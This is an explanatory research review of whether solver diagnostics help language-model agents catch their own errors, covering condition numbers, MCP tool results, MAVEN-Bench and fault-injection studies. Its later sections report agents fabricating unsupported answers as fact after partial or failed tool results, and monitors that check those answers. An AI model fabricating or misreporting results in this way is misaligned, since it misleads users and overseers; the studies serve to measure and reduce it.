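# Do solver diagnostics in tool output help language-model agents find and fix their own errors?

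## What numerical diagnostics tell an agent

A solver is a numerical program that solves equations, fits a model to data or searches for a best design. Solver diagnostics are information it returns about the quality of its result, such as whether it ran out of steps, how closely the answer satisfies the equations, or how strongly small errors in the input could distort the answer. Engineers use these diagnostics to decide whether to trust a computation. Language models now run solvers too, and it is an open question whether showing them the diagnostics makes them catch and correct mistakes, or whether the diagnostics mainly help the people who grade the models afterwards. Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would give one model the same tasks with and without the diagnostics, so the evidence has to come from similar experiments.

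### How an agent reads a tool's result

An agent is a language model that works in a loop of calling a tool, reading the result, and choosing its next step. The model only writes text. The code around it, called the harness, runs the calls and controls how much of each result reaches the model.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its July 2026 specification, *Tools* (2026), describes how the model picks a tool from a list and the client, which is the harness's end of the connection, sends the tool's name and arguments to a server. The server runs the tool and returns a result, which the client passes to the model. In the specification's example, a weather tool receives the argument "New York" and returns a line of text with the temperature and cloud cover, plus a field named isError set to false.

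If the tool is a linear-equation solver instead of the weather service, its arguments are a matrix and a right-hand side, and its result is a list of numbers. Unless the tool's author adds something, the model can judge the result only by those numbers and the absence of an error mark. An error mark covers failures that the tool detects, such as a departure date in the past, but not silent failures, which are wrong or unusable results that look like successes. Diagnostic metadata, which is information about how trustworthy a result is, separate from the result itself, could help the model recognize silent failures.

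Solver status is the simplest item of such metadata. Many solvers start from a guess and improve it until it meets a stopping rule or the solver reaches its limit on the number of steps. The status records how the run ended, such as "converged", "iteration limit reached" or "infeasible", which in optimization means that no values satisfy all the constraints at once. Samplers, which draw random values from a probability distribution, have their own convergence checks. The convergence flag is the part of a solver's status that records whether the method met its stopping rule. Meeting the rule doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, as a system of two equations can show.

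### A small residual and a wrong answer

The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1.

Suppose a solver returns (0, 2) instead. The left-hand sides are then 2 and 2.0002, so the first equation holds exactly and the second is off by 0.0001. The residual, which is the right-hand sides minus the left-hand sides, is (0, −0.0001). A solver that stops when the residual is below 0.001 would accept this answer and set its convergence flag to true. Yet each unknown is off by 1, which is 100% of its true value. This can happen because the equations describe two almost parallel lines, so a point far from where they cross can still lie very close to both.

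Whoever needs the solver doesn't know the true solution, and so can't compute the error directly. They can always compute the residual, and the condition number relates it to the error. The condition number is the size of the matrix multiplied by the size of its inverse. In the maximum norm, the size of a vector is its largest entry in absolute value, and the size of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. College of Charleston's *Error bounds for linear algebra, matrix norms, condition numbers, etc* proves the row-sum formula. Here the matrix has size 2.0001 and its inverse, with rows (10,001, −10,000) and (−10,000, 10,000), has size 20,001, so the condition number is about 40,004.

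The link to the error takes two steps. Multiplying the error by the matrix gives the residual, so the error equals the inverse times the residual and is at most the size of the inverse times the size of the residual. The right-hand side, for its part, is the matrix times the solution, so the solution cannot be smaller than the size of the right-hand side divided by the size of the matrix. Dividing the first bound by the second gives

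relative error ≤ condition number × (size of residual ÷ size of right-hand side).

The quotient in brackets is the relative residual, here 0.0001 ÷ 2.0001, or about 0.00005. Multiplying it by the condition number, 40,004, gives an error bound of about 2. This bound allows an error of up to 200%, so the small residual does not show that the solution is accurate. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose condition number is 2, the same relative residual would guarantee an error of at most 0.01%.

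Larger systems behave the same way. In the University of Colorado's *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system*, a candidate solution is off by only 0.00001 in each of five equations, but it gives −12.4 for the third unknown, whose true value is 2.52.

A large condition number does not prove on its own that an answer is wrong. *Conditioning of linear systems*, by Driscoll and Braun, gives the rule of thumb that a condition number of 10 to the power t means a loss of roughly t digits of accuracy. Double-precision arithmetic carries about sixteen digits, so a well-written solver can still get about eleven digits right for the two equations above. The condition number also gives only an upper bound on the error, and the actual error is often much smaller. In a College of Charleston example, which used a notoriously sensitive five-by-five system with small random errors in the input, the bound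 was about 0.0019 and the actual relative error was about 0.00003. An agent that treated every large condition number as a failure would raise many false alarms.

### What a status flag leaves open

Status flags need the same kind of interpretation. Homodyne's *Convergence Diagnostics*, a manual page for a package that fits models to scattering data, lists three status values: converged, max_iter and failed. A run that ends with max_iter has reached its step limit, and the manual advises checking the quality of the fit before discarding it. Quality is measured by reduced chi-squared, which is the sum of the squared gaps between model and data, scaled by the measurement noise, divided by the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters. A value near 1 means the gaps are about as large as noise would produce. The package labels a fit good if the value is below 2, and a max_iter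 result that meets this threshold is usable even though the solver never met its convergence criterion.

Conversely, a run can converge with a reduced chi-squared above 10. The manual lists the likely causes as a wrong analysis mode, a wrong input value or bad data. In this case, the optimizer has found the best parameters for a model that does not describe the experiment.

A fit can be checked against data, but a system of equations has no such outside check, so the status flag can look perfect even when the agent has entered the wrong problem. Suppose an agent types 1.001 instead of 1.0001 when it passes the two equations to the solver. The solver returns (1.9, 0.1), which satisfies the mistyped equations exactly but is off by 90% for the original problem. The status is converged, the residual is zero apart from rounding, and the condition number is about 4,004, a tenth of its value for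 the correct system. These diagnostics look at least as good as they would for the correct system, so the agent could find the error only by comparing its input with the original problem statement.

### Noticing, diagnosing, repairing, reporting

A diagnostic could help an agent notice a problem, find its cause, choose a remedy, and decide whether to report the result. An agent can easily succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next.

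To notice that the answer (0, 2) is wrong, an agent has to multiply the residual by the condition number, because neither looks alarming alone. The residual is tiny, and the condition number of 40,004 is far below the level at which software usually issues a warning. The diagnostic code in VeraGrid, a power-grid simulation package, has a default warning threshold of 10^12, so it would not warn the agent here.

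The same pair of numbers can have several causes. The solver may have stopped too early, or whoever wrote the model may have entered nearly the same equation twice. Chen and Yin (2026) start from this ambiguity in *Training Numerical Intelligence via Auto-Diagnosis and Skill Discovery*, which describes their system for improving solvers. They separate observable behaviour, such as residual histories and convergence logs, from the diagnosis that explains it and the numerical method that would fix it, and they argue that current agents don't clearly distinguish the three.

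The remedy depends on the cause. If the solver stopped too early, a stricter stopping rule or a direct method will produce (1, 1). If the second equation is an accidental near-copy of the first, more computing will not help and the agent has to revisit the mathematical model. A tool can help by listing recovery options, the valid next steps open to the agent, but few error messages seem to do so in a usable form. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, provoked 21 harmless failures on ten MCP servers and recorded what software could learn from each result. The machine-readable fields showed that something had failed in 18 cases but never identified the specific cause. With the accompanying prose, the cause could be identified in 19 cases, but no message contained a complete repair that a program could have carried out. Most of the failures were calls to nonexistent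 tools or arguments of the wrong type, which are much simpler than a numerical breakdown, and Mehan was the only person who classified them.

*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested how agents that could use only the server's tools handled expired login credentials. They recovered in 45% of trials when the error message gave a terminal command as the remedy, and in 84% when it named the login tool instead. The failure was equally visible in both conditions, so the difference came from whether the agents could use the remedy.

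Even after a flawless computation, the agent must still decide whether to report the result. Suppose the number 2.0001 in the second equation is a measurement, accurate to within 0.0001. The true value could then be anywhere from 2.0000 to 2.0002, so y could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and no solver can narrow that range. The agent can report that x and y add up to 2, but it should abstain on their separate values by answering that the data do not determine them. Abstaining differs from self-correction, in which an agent revises its own earlier output, and an experiment that scores only the final number may count a justified abstention as a failure.

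### Shown to the agent or logged for graders

Diagnostic information can't help with any of these steps if the model doesn't see it, and much of it is never shown to the model. In VeraGrid, for example, the wrapper around the linear solver estimates the condition number (only for small dense matrices, because the estimate takes a lot of computation), records any failure message, and notes whether it had to fall back on a least-squares method. It sends all of this to a log, a context object and an optional collector intended for later analysis, but returns only the solution vector. An agent would learn of the fallback only if the tool copied the record into its result.

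The harness can also keep a warning from reaching the model. When Driscoll and Braun's Python code solves a 14-by-14 system, it prints a warning that the matrix is ill-conditioned but still returns an answer, with an error above 100%. Python normally writes such warnings to standard error, separately from ordinary output. In an example from *ToolMessage*, part of the documentation for the widely used agent framework LangChain, the harness sends the model only the ordinary output and keeps the full record, including standard error, as an "artifact" for other code. An agent in that setup would see the wrong numbers without the warning.

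Other interfaces specify which parts of a tool's output the model sees. According to OpenAI's *Reference* for building ChatGPT apps, the model reads a result's structured content verbatim, whereas a second field, _meta, reaches only the on-screen component. Under MCP, servers could once report some invalid arguments as protocol errors, which the client intercepts. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal the project has since adopted, describes a case in the coding tool Cursor where the model supplied a date in the past, never saw why the server had rejected it, and sent the same request three times. The proposal moved such errors into the results that clients should pass to the model. It offers no measurements, but the example shows how hiding the reason for an error can keep a model from correcting it.

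Solver diagnostics can help graders even if the agent never reads them. A log with residuals and condition numbers lets an evaluator tell a verified answer from a lucky one. *MAVEN* (Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) attaches such metadata to every stored result in its benchmark, MAVEN-Bench, both for this reason and to study how the metadata affects agents. Better logs can change an agent's score without changing its behaviour, because the grader can now spot unverified steps. An experiment to show that diagnostics help the agent therefore has to vary what the agent sees while keeping the tasks, tools and grading fixed.

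## The MAVEN-Bench proposal and what its results show

MAVEN-Bench is a set of mathematics and physics problems for tool-using agents, and its designers proposed using it to study how diagnostic metadata affects an agent's behaviour. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* first described the benchmark in October 2025, and Ghugarkar and colleagues published a revised description in May 2026. The benchmark was called "MAVEN" in the October paper. By May, that was the name of the software that helps models work through the problems, previously called the CoreThink Agentic Reasoner, and the benchmark had become MAVEN-Bench. Both papers report the same benchmark scores, so they amount to one set of evidence. CoreThink AI, the company behind the software, supported the October work and employs Ghugarkar.

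### Diagnostics attached to every stored result

Each problem comes with a reference solution that lists the tools to call, the exact inputs, the expected outputs, and the tolerance for counting a number as correct. Every stored result also includes solver status, convergence metrics, condition numbers, and a record of how the software simplified a symbolic expression. The designers also document known pitfalls and recommend a check for each. These include division by small numbers, near-singular matrices (such as the matrix for two almost parallel lines), and ambiguous branch cuts, where a function such as the complex logarithm has several valid values and the software has to pick one.

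In both papers, the metadata is meant for graders as well as for research on agents. Graders can use it to catch correct-looking answers produced by "reckless numerics", and for that it only needs to be logged. Studying how it affects an agent's behaviour and error correction would require runs with and without the diagnostics visible to the agent, and neither paper reports such runs.

### What reaches the agent and what reaches the grader

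The benchmark stores results on a server that the agent can query later. The papers call this arrangement the Model Context Protocol, but storing intermediate results under step identifiers is the benchmark's addition to what that name usually covers.

A short example in both papers shows the exchange. The first request is for a tool to differentiate At³ − Bt² + Ct and store the result. The response contains the derivative, 3At² − 2Bt + C, and a separate diagnostics field, which in the October version records that the result is symbolic and simplified. A second request retrieves the stored derivative. It specifies only the expression field, and the server returns the expression without the diagnostics. An agent retrieving an old result would therefore see its condition number only if it requested it.

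The example puts diagnostics in the tool's response, but it doesn't establish that the model receives them, because the harness could drop the field before building the model's next prompt. The October paper describes problems with conditioning and adds that agents must detect and adapt to "such warnings" to score highly, which suggests that the designers expected the model to see the diagnostics. Neither paper states what the harness copies into the prompt, or shows a response containing a condition number or a failed convergence flag. It is also unclear whether the agent receives the list of pitfalls and recommended checks, which would be a much stronger hint than a number.

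The grader's input is described more clearly than the agent's. The harness records the diagnostic metadata along with the tool calls, intermediate results and final answer, and the automated judge receives the problem, the full record of calls, the tool outputs and the answer. The harness code would show what the agent sees. The October paper gives the address of a source-code repository, while according to the May version, the server and client examples will be released upon acceptance.

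Other benchmarks make this distinction explicitly. *RSI-PDEbench* (2026), which tests agents on partial differential equations, includes tasks that require the agent to identify a hidden equation. Its evaluator computes a residual using the true equation, but only after the agent has finished, because the residual would otherwise help the agent pick the right equation. Even for grading, the residual is an imperfect guide to accuracy. In two sets of runs with Claude Opus 5.5, the set with the slightly lower median error (0.00043 against 0.00045) had the higher median residual (0.00046 against 0.00039).

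### Tasks, rules and scoring

MAVEN-Bench has 100 problem templates from calculus, algebra, linear algebra, mechanics, thermodynamics, electromagnetism and applied mathematics. Specialists wrote the initial problems. The designers then added distracting terms, rearranged the algebra, and chose some parameter values that make the computation numerically unstable. They ran the reference solutions with altered solver tolerances and slightly altered inputs to check that the expected answers held up. Human reviewers audited the result.

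A template can produce an easy problem with one set of values and an ill-conditioned problem with another. The published scores don't measure the effect of changing the values, since each model attempted only one problem per template, 100 in all. The papers also don't report separate scores for the ill-conditioned problems, where diagnostics should matter most.

MAVEN-Bench requires an agent to do every computation through a tool, make only one tool call per reply, and end with a fixed completion phrase. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scores the record of the run out of 100. Up to 70 points are for tool use, meaning suitable tools, well-formed inputs and a sufficient sequence of calls. Another 20 are for correct intermediate and final results, and the last 10 are for approach, which covers verification, units, conditioning and avoiding unsupported shortcuts.

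The designers also define a verification score, which measures whether the agent ran explicit checks and interpreted them correctly. One of their examples is accepting a solution based on its residual. This score would be the most informative measure of how agents use diagnostics, but it is missing from the results tables in both papers.

### Scores with and without the scaffold

The MAVEN software is a scaffold, a layer of code and instructions that organizes how a model works through a task. It first extracts the relevant facts from the conversation into a buffer. It then formulates one small, testable subtask, builds the tool call and runs it. It adds the output, diagnostics, provenance and the result of a verification step to the buffer, and if verification fails, it revises the subtask or the call. Ghugarkar and colleagues ran five models on MAVEN-Bench with and without the scaffold.

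| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MAVEN | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 48% | 71% | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 66% | 34 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43% | 59% | 16 |
| Grok-4 | 55% | 69% | 14 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 6% | 54% | 48 |

The gains are too large and too consistent to be mostly chance. With 100 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores near 50% has a standard error of about 7. Even Grok-4's gain is twice that. The scaffold clearly helped these five models, but they all date from 2025, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of how much it would help current models.

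It's much harder to say which part of the scaffold helped. Breaking the task into subtasks, storing earlier results, checking each step and retrying after a failed check could each raise accuracy without any solver diagnostics. The papers don't specify whether the scaffold's verification step reads a convergence flag or just substitutes the answer back into the equation. The benchmark's tools return diagnostics with or without the scaffold, so the comparison measures the effect of the scaffold, not of providing diagnostics.

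The same paper's results on a different benchmark strengthen this objection. On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests general function calling rather than numerical work, the scaffold raised GPT-5 from 33.5% to 51.5% and Llama-4-Maverick from 23.5% to 46%. Much of the benefit evidently doesn't depend on condition numbers or convergence flags. Both models gained more on MAVEN-Bench, so diagnostics may have had some effect there. But MAVEN-Bench also has longer chains of computation and stricter rules, and a scaffold that plans one call at a time would help with both.

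### What the rules and the judge add to the gains

GPT-5 scored 32% without the scaffold, well below GPT-OSS-120b, a smaller model from the same company, though it was not worse at calculus. The papers report that some of the more capable models broke the rule of one tool call per reply, and GPT-5 had the lowest tool-use score in the table, 43.3 out of 70. In the May paper, accuracy counts only runs that follow the protocol, so an agent could solve a problem correctly and still fail it by making two calls in one reply. Part of GPT-5's gain may therefore come from better compliance. The harness flags every violation, but the papers don't publish the rates, so readers can't tell how much of the gain compliance explains.

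The two versions also treat violations differently. When a model breaks the rules, the harness can try to reconstruct the sequence of calls it apparently intended. According to *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling*, the judge scores reconstructed runs under the same rubric as the others, but Ghugarkar and colleagues exclude them from the clean successes. The papers don't explain why the scores are nevertheless identical. The October accuracies may already have excluded such runs, or the exclusion may have changed nothing.

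For GPT-OSS-120b, the scaffold raised the judge's total mark from 88.9 to 95.1. Tool use accounts for 4.8 points of the increase, approach for 0.8 and correctness for 0.7, with a small rounding difference. The approach mark, which covers the handling of conditioning, was already 8.7 out of 10 without the scaffold, so it had little room to rise. Diagnostics may still have contributed to the tool-use gain, because an agent that switched to a more stable solver after seeing a high condition number could earn tool-use points for it. But the tool-use mark also covers ordinary matters such as well-formed inputs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diagnostics.

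The language-model judge may also reward agents for showing their checks. It scores the recorded run and isn't instructed to infer missing computations, so an agent that writes out every check can score higher than one that reaches the same conclusion silently, and the scaffold makes checks explicit. Ghugarkar and colleagues calibrated the judge on separate problems and had people audit a sample of its decisions, but they don't report how often the auditors agreed with the judge. They list judge bias as a limitation, along with the possibility that the one-call rule disadvantages models built for more flexible work.

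### The missing ablation

An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system and holds the rest fixed. The benchmark's templates are well suited to an ablation that would remove the diagnostics from the agent's view.

The equations x + y = 2 and x + (1 + ε)y = 2 + ε have the solution x = 1, y = 1 for any nonzero ε. Setting ε = 0.0001 gives the nearly parallel equations, which have a condition number of about 40,004, and a solver that stops at a residual below 0.001 can return (0, 2). With ε = 1, the condition number is 9, and the same stopping rule limits the error to about 0.3%. Experimenters could give an agent both problems, each with and without the residual and condition number in the tool's response. If these diagnostics help, the agent should correct more answers to the ill-conditioned problem when it sees them. The well-conditioned problem would show whether the diagnostics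 also make the agent recompute needlessly or reject good answers.

The grader would need the same full log in every condition. Final answers would also be a safer outcome to measure than the judge's marks, since a judge that saw diagnostics in only half the transcripts might treat those transcripts differently. Running the experiment with and without the scaffold would show whether an agent needs a verification routine before it can benefit from the diagnostics.

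No published study appears to have done this as of December 2026, on MAVEN-Bench or elsewhere. The closest later work on numerical solvers is by Chen and Yin, whose system has an agent diagnose why a solver performs badly, search the literature for a suitable method, and write an improved solver. One of their cases shows how much an agent can learn by interpreting a residual. A solver written by the model Qwen3.8-2.4T had to find the cheapest way to run power-grid generators within the grid's limits, and it failed on most of the problems. On the failing cases, the residual for the optimality conditions was always about 3,718.9. The agent recognized this as the size of the cost function's gradient at the starting point, a sign that the solver had barely moved. It traced the stall to badly scaled quantities and found a rescaling method in a 2006 paper. The solver's pass rate on hidden test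 cases rose from 14% to 98%.

Chen and Yin ran no ablation on those grid problems, but they ran one on power-flow equations and stiff differential equations. They asked each model to improve its solver without the diagnoses or the methods found in the literature. The error fell in four of nine comparisons and rose in five, whereas the full system reduced it in all nine. The ablation removed the diagnoses and the methods together, so the benefit could come from either. The agent also produced the diagnoses through a long investigation, with tests drawn from published papers and checked on thousands of cases, which is far more than a status flag in a tool's response provides.

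Several experiments vary what a model reads while keeping more of the setup fixed, but they test other kinds of information. *Grammar-Aware Literate Generative Mathematical Programming with Compiler-in-the-Loop* (2026) varies the detail in compiler messages, and *From Score to Diagnosis* (2026) compares a bare error score with evidence about where a fitted formula fails. In both, the fuller information helped more, though in the second only some of the solvers benefited strongly. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) attached reliability labels to search results and told the models to consider the labels. In one comparison, a "Low" label reduced adoption of corrupted results only from 81.9% to 78.0%.

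## What agents catch when tools give no warning

Solver diagnostics can help only with errors an agent would otherwise miss, so their value depends on how many errors agents catch unaided. Researchers have measured this by asking models to review their own answers without new information, and by secretly corrupting tool results. None of these experiments used a numerical solver, but many recreated silent failures.

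### Self-correction without feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to correct itself without test results, error messages or other outside help. Models struggled to do this on reasoning tasks, and their answers sometimes got worse.

A review can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, measure both. Their error correction rate (ECR) is the share of wrong answers that a review makes right, and their error introduction rate (EIR) is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the initial accuracy, one round of review adds (1 − a) × ECR to the accuracy and takes away a × EIR. Accuracy therefore rises only if

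ECR ÷ EIR > a ÷ (1 − a).

Suppose a review repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 8.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses 0.7. As *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes, this effect matters especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and already get most questions right. Small changes in the rate of spoiled answers (EIR) can determine whether review raises or lowers accuracy. A prompt to verify first lowered GPT-4o-mini's EIR from 2% to 0% and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2.

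The same arithmetic applies to false alarms from diagnostics. The more accurate the agent already is, the fewer of them it can afford.

A model can appear to correct itself when it has only restated the same answer in a form that the grading script can read. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates this format repair from changes of content, and shows that counting it as correction can reverse the conclusion about whether self-correction helped.

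Models may miss their own errors because they lack the knowledge to spot them or because they don't check. To tell these causes apart, Tsui (2025) tested 14 non-reasoning models in *Self-Correction Bench*, placing the same error in the user's message and, separately, at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. In one example, a model corrected the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in its own reply.

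Tsui defines a model's "blind spot" as 1 minus the ratio of its accuracy when the error is its own to its accuracy when the error is the user's. A model that reaches the right answer in 21% of cases with its own errors and 60% with the user's has a blind spot of 65%. The average over the 14 models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct the error but didn't use it.

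The 64.5% figure is a poor guide to how often agents miss errors in practice because the errors were planted, and Tsui warns against using it that way. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as outside text, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Models also often fail to locate a mistake even when they know the answer is wrong. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave six models incorrect step-by-step solutions and asked for the first wrong step. On 1,002 solutions to grade-school problems, GPT-4o found it in 54% of cases, and in 64% when it also had a correct reference solution. On harder problems, the reference solution raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 39% to 44%. Accuracy rose to 49% when the model first used the reference to rewrite the student's solution, keeping the method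 and limiting the changes. Models' ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to their ability to find the error in a solution to it.

These models date from 2024, so current ones probably do better, but the result is still relevant to what a diagnostic needs to contain. A reference solution shows that the student's answer is wrong but not where the student went wrong, and a large residual doesn't locate the error either. In earlier experiments, which *The Calibration Floor* summarizes, Tyen and colleagues found that models can fix an error once they are told where it is.

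### Breaking tools on purpose

A model receives a tool's result as text from outside, which might make it easier to question than the model's own words. Experimenters can test this with fault injection, where they make a component fail at a known point and observe how the rest of the system responds. With agents, the harness usually intercepts a tool call and substitutes an error message or a wrong result. The experimenter knows the right result and can also run the same task without the fault, as a clean task.

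In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with a broken calculator. They gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with three integers and two operations, along with a calculator's output. In the broken condition, they changed a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign. For a true answer of 25, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25. Models tended to copy the false output and make up a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47 points lower than without a calculator.

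Sun and colleagues then added hints to the prompt. One was a disclaimer that the tool can give incorrect answers and that the model should verify them. Another combined the disclaimer with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the tool's output. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer alone raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on broken tool outputs from 46% to 81%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

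The confidence score is the closest thing in this experiment to a solver diagnostic. Sun and colleagues computed it from how closely the characters of the false output matched those of the true answer, so it carried information about the error. Yet for each of the five models, accuracy with the score was within two points of accuracy with the disclaimer alone. The exception was Command-R when the prompt also included worked examples, where the score raised its accuracy from 23% to 53%.

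This is likely because a model can redo a sum of three integers without a tool. The disclaimer only had to make the model check, and after that it no longer needed the score. An agent can't check the solution of a large linear system without a tool, so a general disclaimer would probably help less there, and specific evidence about the result might help more.

### ToolMaze and the gap between visible and silent faults

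Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) extended fault injection to longer tasks in *When Tools Fail*. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 270 simulated tools and 400 tasks, such as finding a share price and converting it to euros. Each task comes in a clean version and four faulty ones. An explicit fault returns an error message, such as "Gateway Timeout". An implicit fault returns well-formed data that cannot be right, such as a negative stock count or contradictory dates. Either kind can be transient or permanent. A transient fault affects only the first call, so a retry will work. If the fault is permanent, the agent has to find another route, or stop and report the failure if there is none.

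The recovery rate is the share of encountered faults for which the agent carried out a valid remedy, including stopping when that was justified. The averages below are for nine models given a prompt warning that tools may fail.

| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: error message | 81% | 38% |
| Implicit: plausible wrong data | 28% | 18% |

The models did worse without the warning in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the clean tasks, 49% of those with an explicit transient fault, and only 6% of those with an implicit fault. The warning raised its success rate on implicit faults to between 25% and 28%, and raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's on implicit transient faults from 7% to 43%. Telling an agent to expect trouble can therefore help a great deal even if nothing identifies the faulty result. A study of diagnostics has to include such a prompt as a comparison,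 because otherwise researchers might credit a diagnostic's content with an effect that any reminder would have had.

Both prompts forbade the agent from replacing a tool's result with its own knowledge, which may have made it more willing to accept bad data. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs with faults, so their results can't show whether the warning also made agents reject good data.

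Larger models did not recover much better. Among the six models with downloadable weights, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on clean tasks but only 5 points in recovery. *When Tools Fail* presents this as evidence that recovery is a separate skill, although the trend is based on only six models from different developers. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) and *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) later used ToolMaze to test ways of catching silent faults.

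### Partial data and fabricated answers

An agent that fails to recover from a tool fault can still report the failure honestly. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents do this. They built 30 tasks around real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine types of fault. A judge model compared each final answer with the known truth and classed it as correct, an honest failure, or a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact).

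Across 2,100 runs with faults, the share of correct answers ranged from 19% for Llama-3.1-8B to 68% for DeepSeek-V4. Fabrication rates ranged from 6% to 26%. Agents with more correct answers did not consistently fabricate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct in 63% of runs, close to DeepSeek-V4's share, but fabricated in 19%, compared with 6% for DeepSeek-V4.

Agents fabricated most often, in 38% of runs, when a tool returned only part of the data and gave no sign that anything was missing. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported a total revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. Agents fabricated in 15% of runs in which the operating system refused access to a file.

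Faults can also differ in where they occur and how hard the affected task is. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran another test that changed only what the tool returned and kept the tasks, the faulty tool and the point of failure the same.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
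| A message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

This well-controlled comparison shows that a visible failure leads to fewer fabrications and more correct answers. But the unavailability message replaced the misleading data, whereas a convergence flag comes with the wrong numbers. An agent that sees "iteration limit reached" next to (0, 2) still has an answer it could report. A fourth condition, in which the tool returned the partial data with a note that rows were missing, would have brought the test closer to solver diagnostics.

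Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying behaviour silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts damaged data when it first receives it and builds on it. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once. Writing out their reasoning before acting gave agents some protection. Across all faults, fabrication rose from 17% to 26% when they had to act without doing so.

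Two remedies reduced fabrication for most faults but did little for partial data. An instruction to report unavailable data and never fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7%, but left the rate for partial data at about 40%. A monitor, which combined a stronger model with code that checked the answer against the tool results, lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate for partial data only fell from 38% to 32%. The monitor never intervened in most of the partial-data runs because it was designed to act after an error. Its code also could not flag a sum that matched the rows the agent had received. A row count or a truncation flag from the tool would have given both the agent and the monitor something to check against.

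*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) examines only what a model reports after a failed call. Its benchmark has 1,024 requests, each for a specific value, such as an account balance, that the model can get only from a tool. The harness forces the model to call the tool and always returns an unusable result, even on a retry. Two of the eight failure types return the status "error". The other six return "ok", but the value is redacted, corrupted, out of date, cut off or missing.

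The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 of the requests. It responded dishonestly in 14.1% of cases, by giving an unsupported value or inventing a reason for withholding one. The rate was 0% when the status was "error" and averaged 19% when it was "ok". Redacted values produced the highest rate, 45.3%.

Models tended to report failures honestly when the tool signalled them clearly, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the content of the results changed along with their status. An "error" result contains no value for the model to repeat. "Ok" results that were cut off before the value or had no usable data led to dishonest responses in only 3.5% and 8.1% of cases, respectively. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when a model presents a garbled or redacted placeholder as the answer, so the 45.3% isn't a rate of invented balances.

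In the same study, an added instruction reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% without any change to the tool's output. The instruction required the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a status line before answering, and listed what counts as a failure. Asking the model to verify the result, without naming a failure state, lowered the rate only to 6.5%. Gemini could evidently recognize most of these bad results once it had to classify them and had an approved alternative to answering.

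This remedy works only if the failure is visible in the data. A model can see that a balance of "#Zx!!" is unusable, but the pair (0, 2) looks like any other solution, and a status line won't help an agent that lacks the residual and the condition number. The benchmark also contains no clean tasks, so it is unknown whether the instruction makes models label good results as failed.

### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

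A tool can also run correctly on the wrong input. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested this case by changing one argument of an agent's first tool call before the tool ran. An agent that asked for the weather in London might get a valid report for Manchester. As with the mistyped equation that a solver solves exactly, the tool has no error to report.

Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models, with the argument changed in one run of each pair. The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. The agents solved 516 tasks in the clean runs but failed 286 of them after the change, and in 157 of those failures they never repeated the call with the right argument. The models are mostly from 2024 and early 2025, and the harness didn't show them the format of the arguments, which explains some of the high error rate in the clean runs.

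The comparison also illustrates how records of tool calls help graders. Gurram's scoring program checked the logged calls and results against the correct ones and estimated an increase of 22.0 points. A panel of three language-model judges compared the final answers with short descriptions of the tasks and estimated an increase of only 2.5 points on the same runs.

Earlier versions of the paper reported that an agent's ability to reject a bad value was unrelated to its ability to recover from one. Gurram has withdrawn that claim. The rejection rate mostly reflected whether an agent had called a tool at all. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of the changed arguments, but in 165 of its 175 runs it called no tool, so there were no arguments to change.

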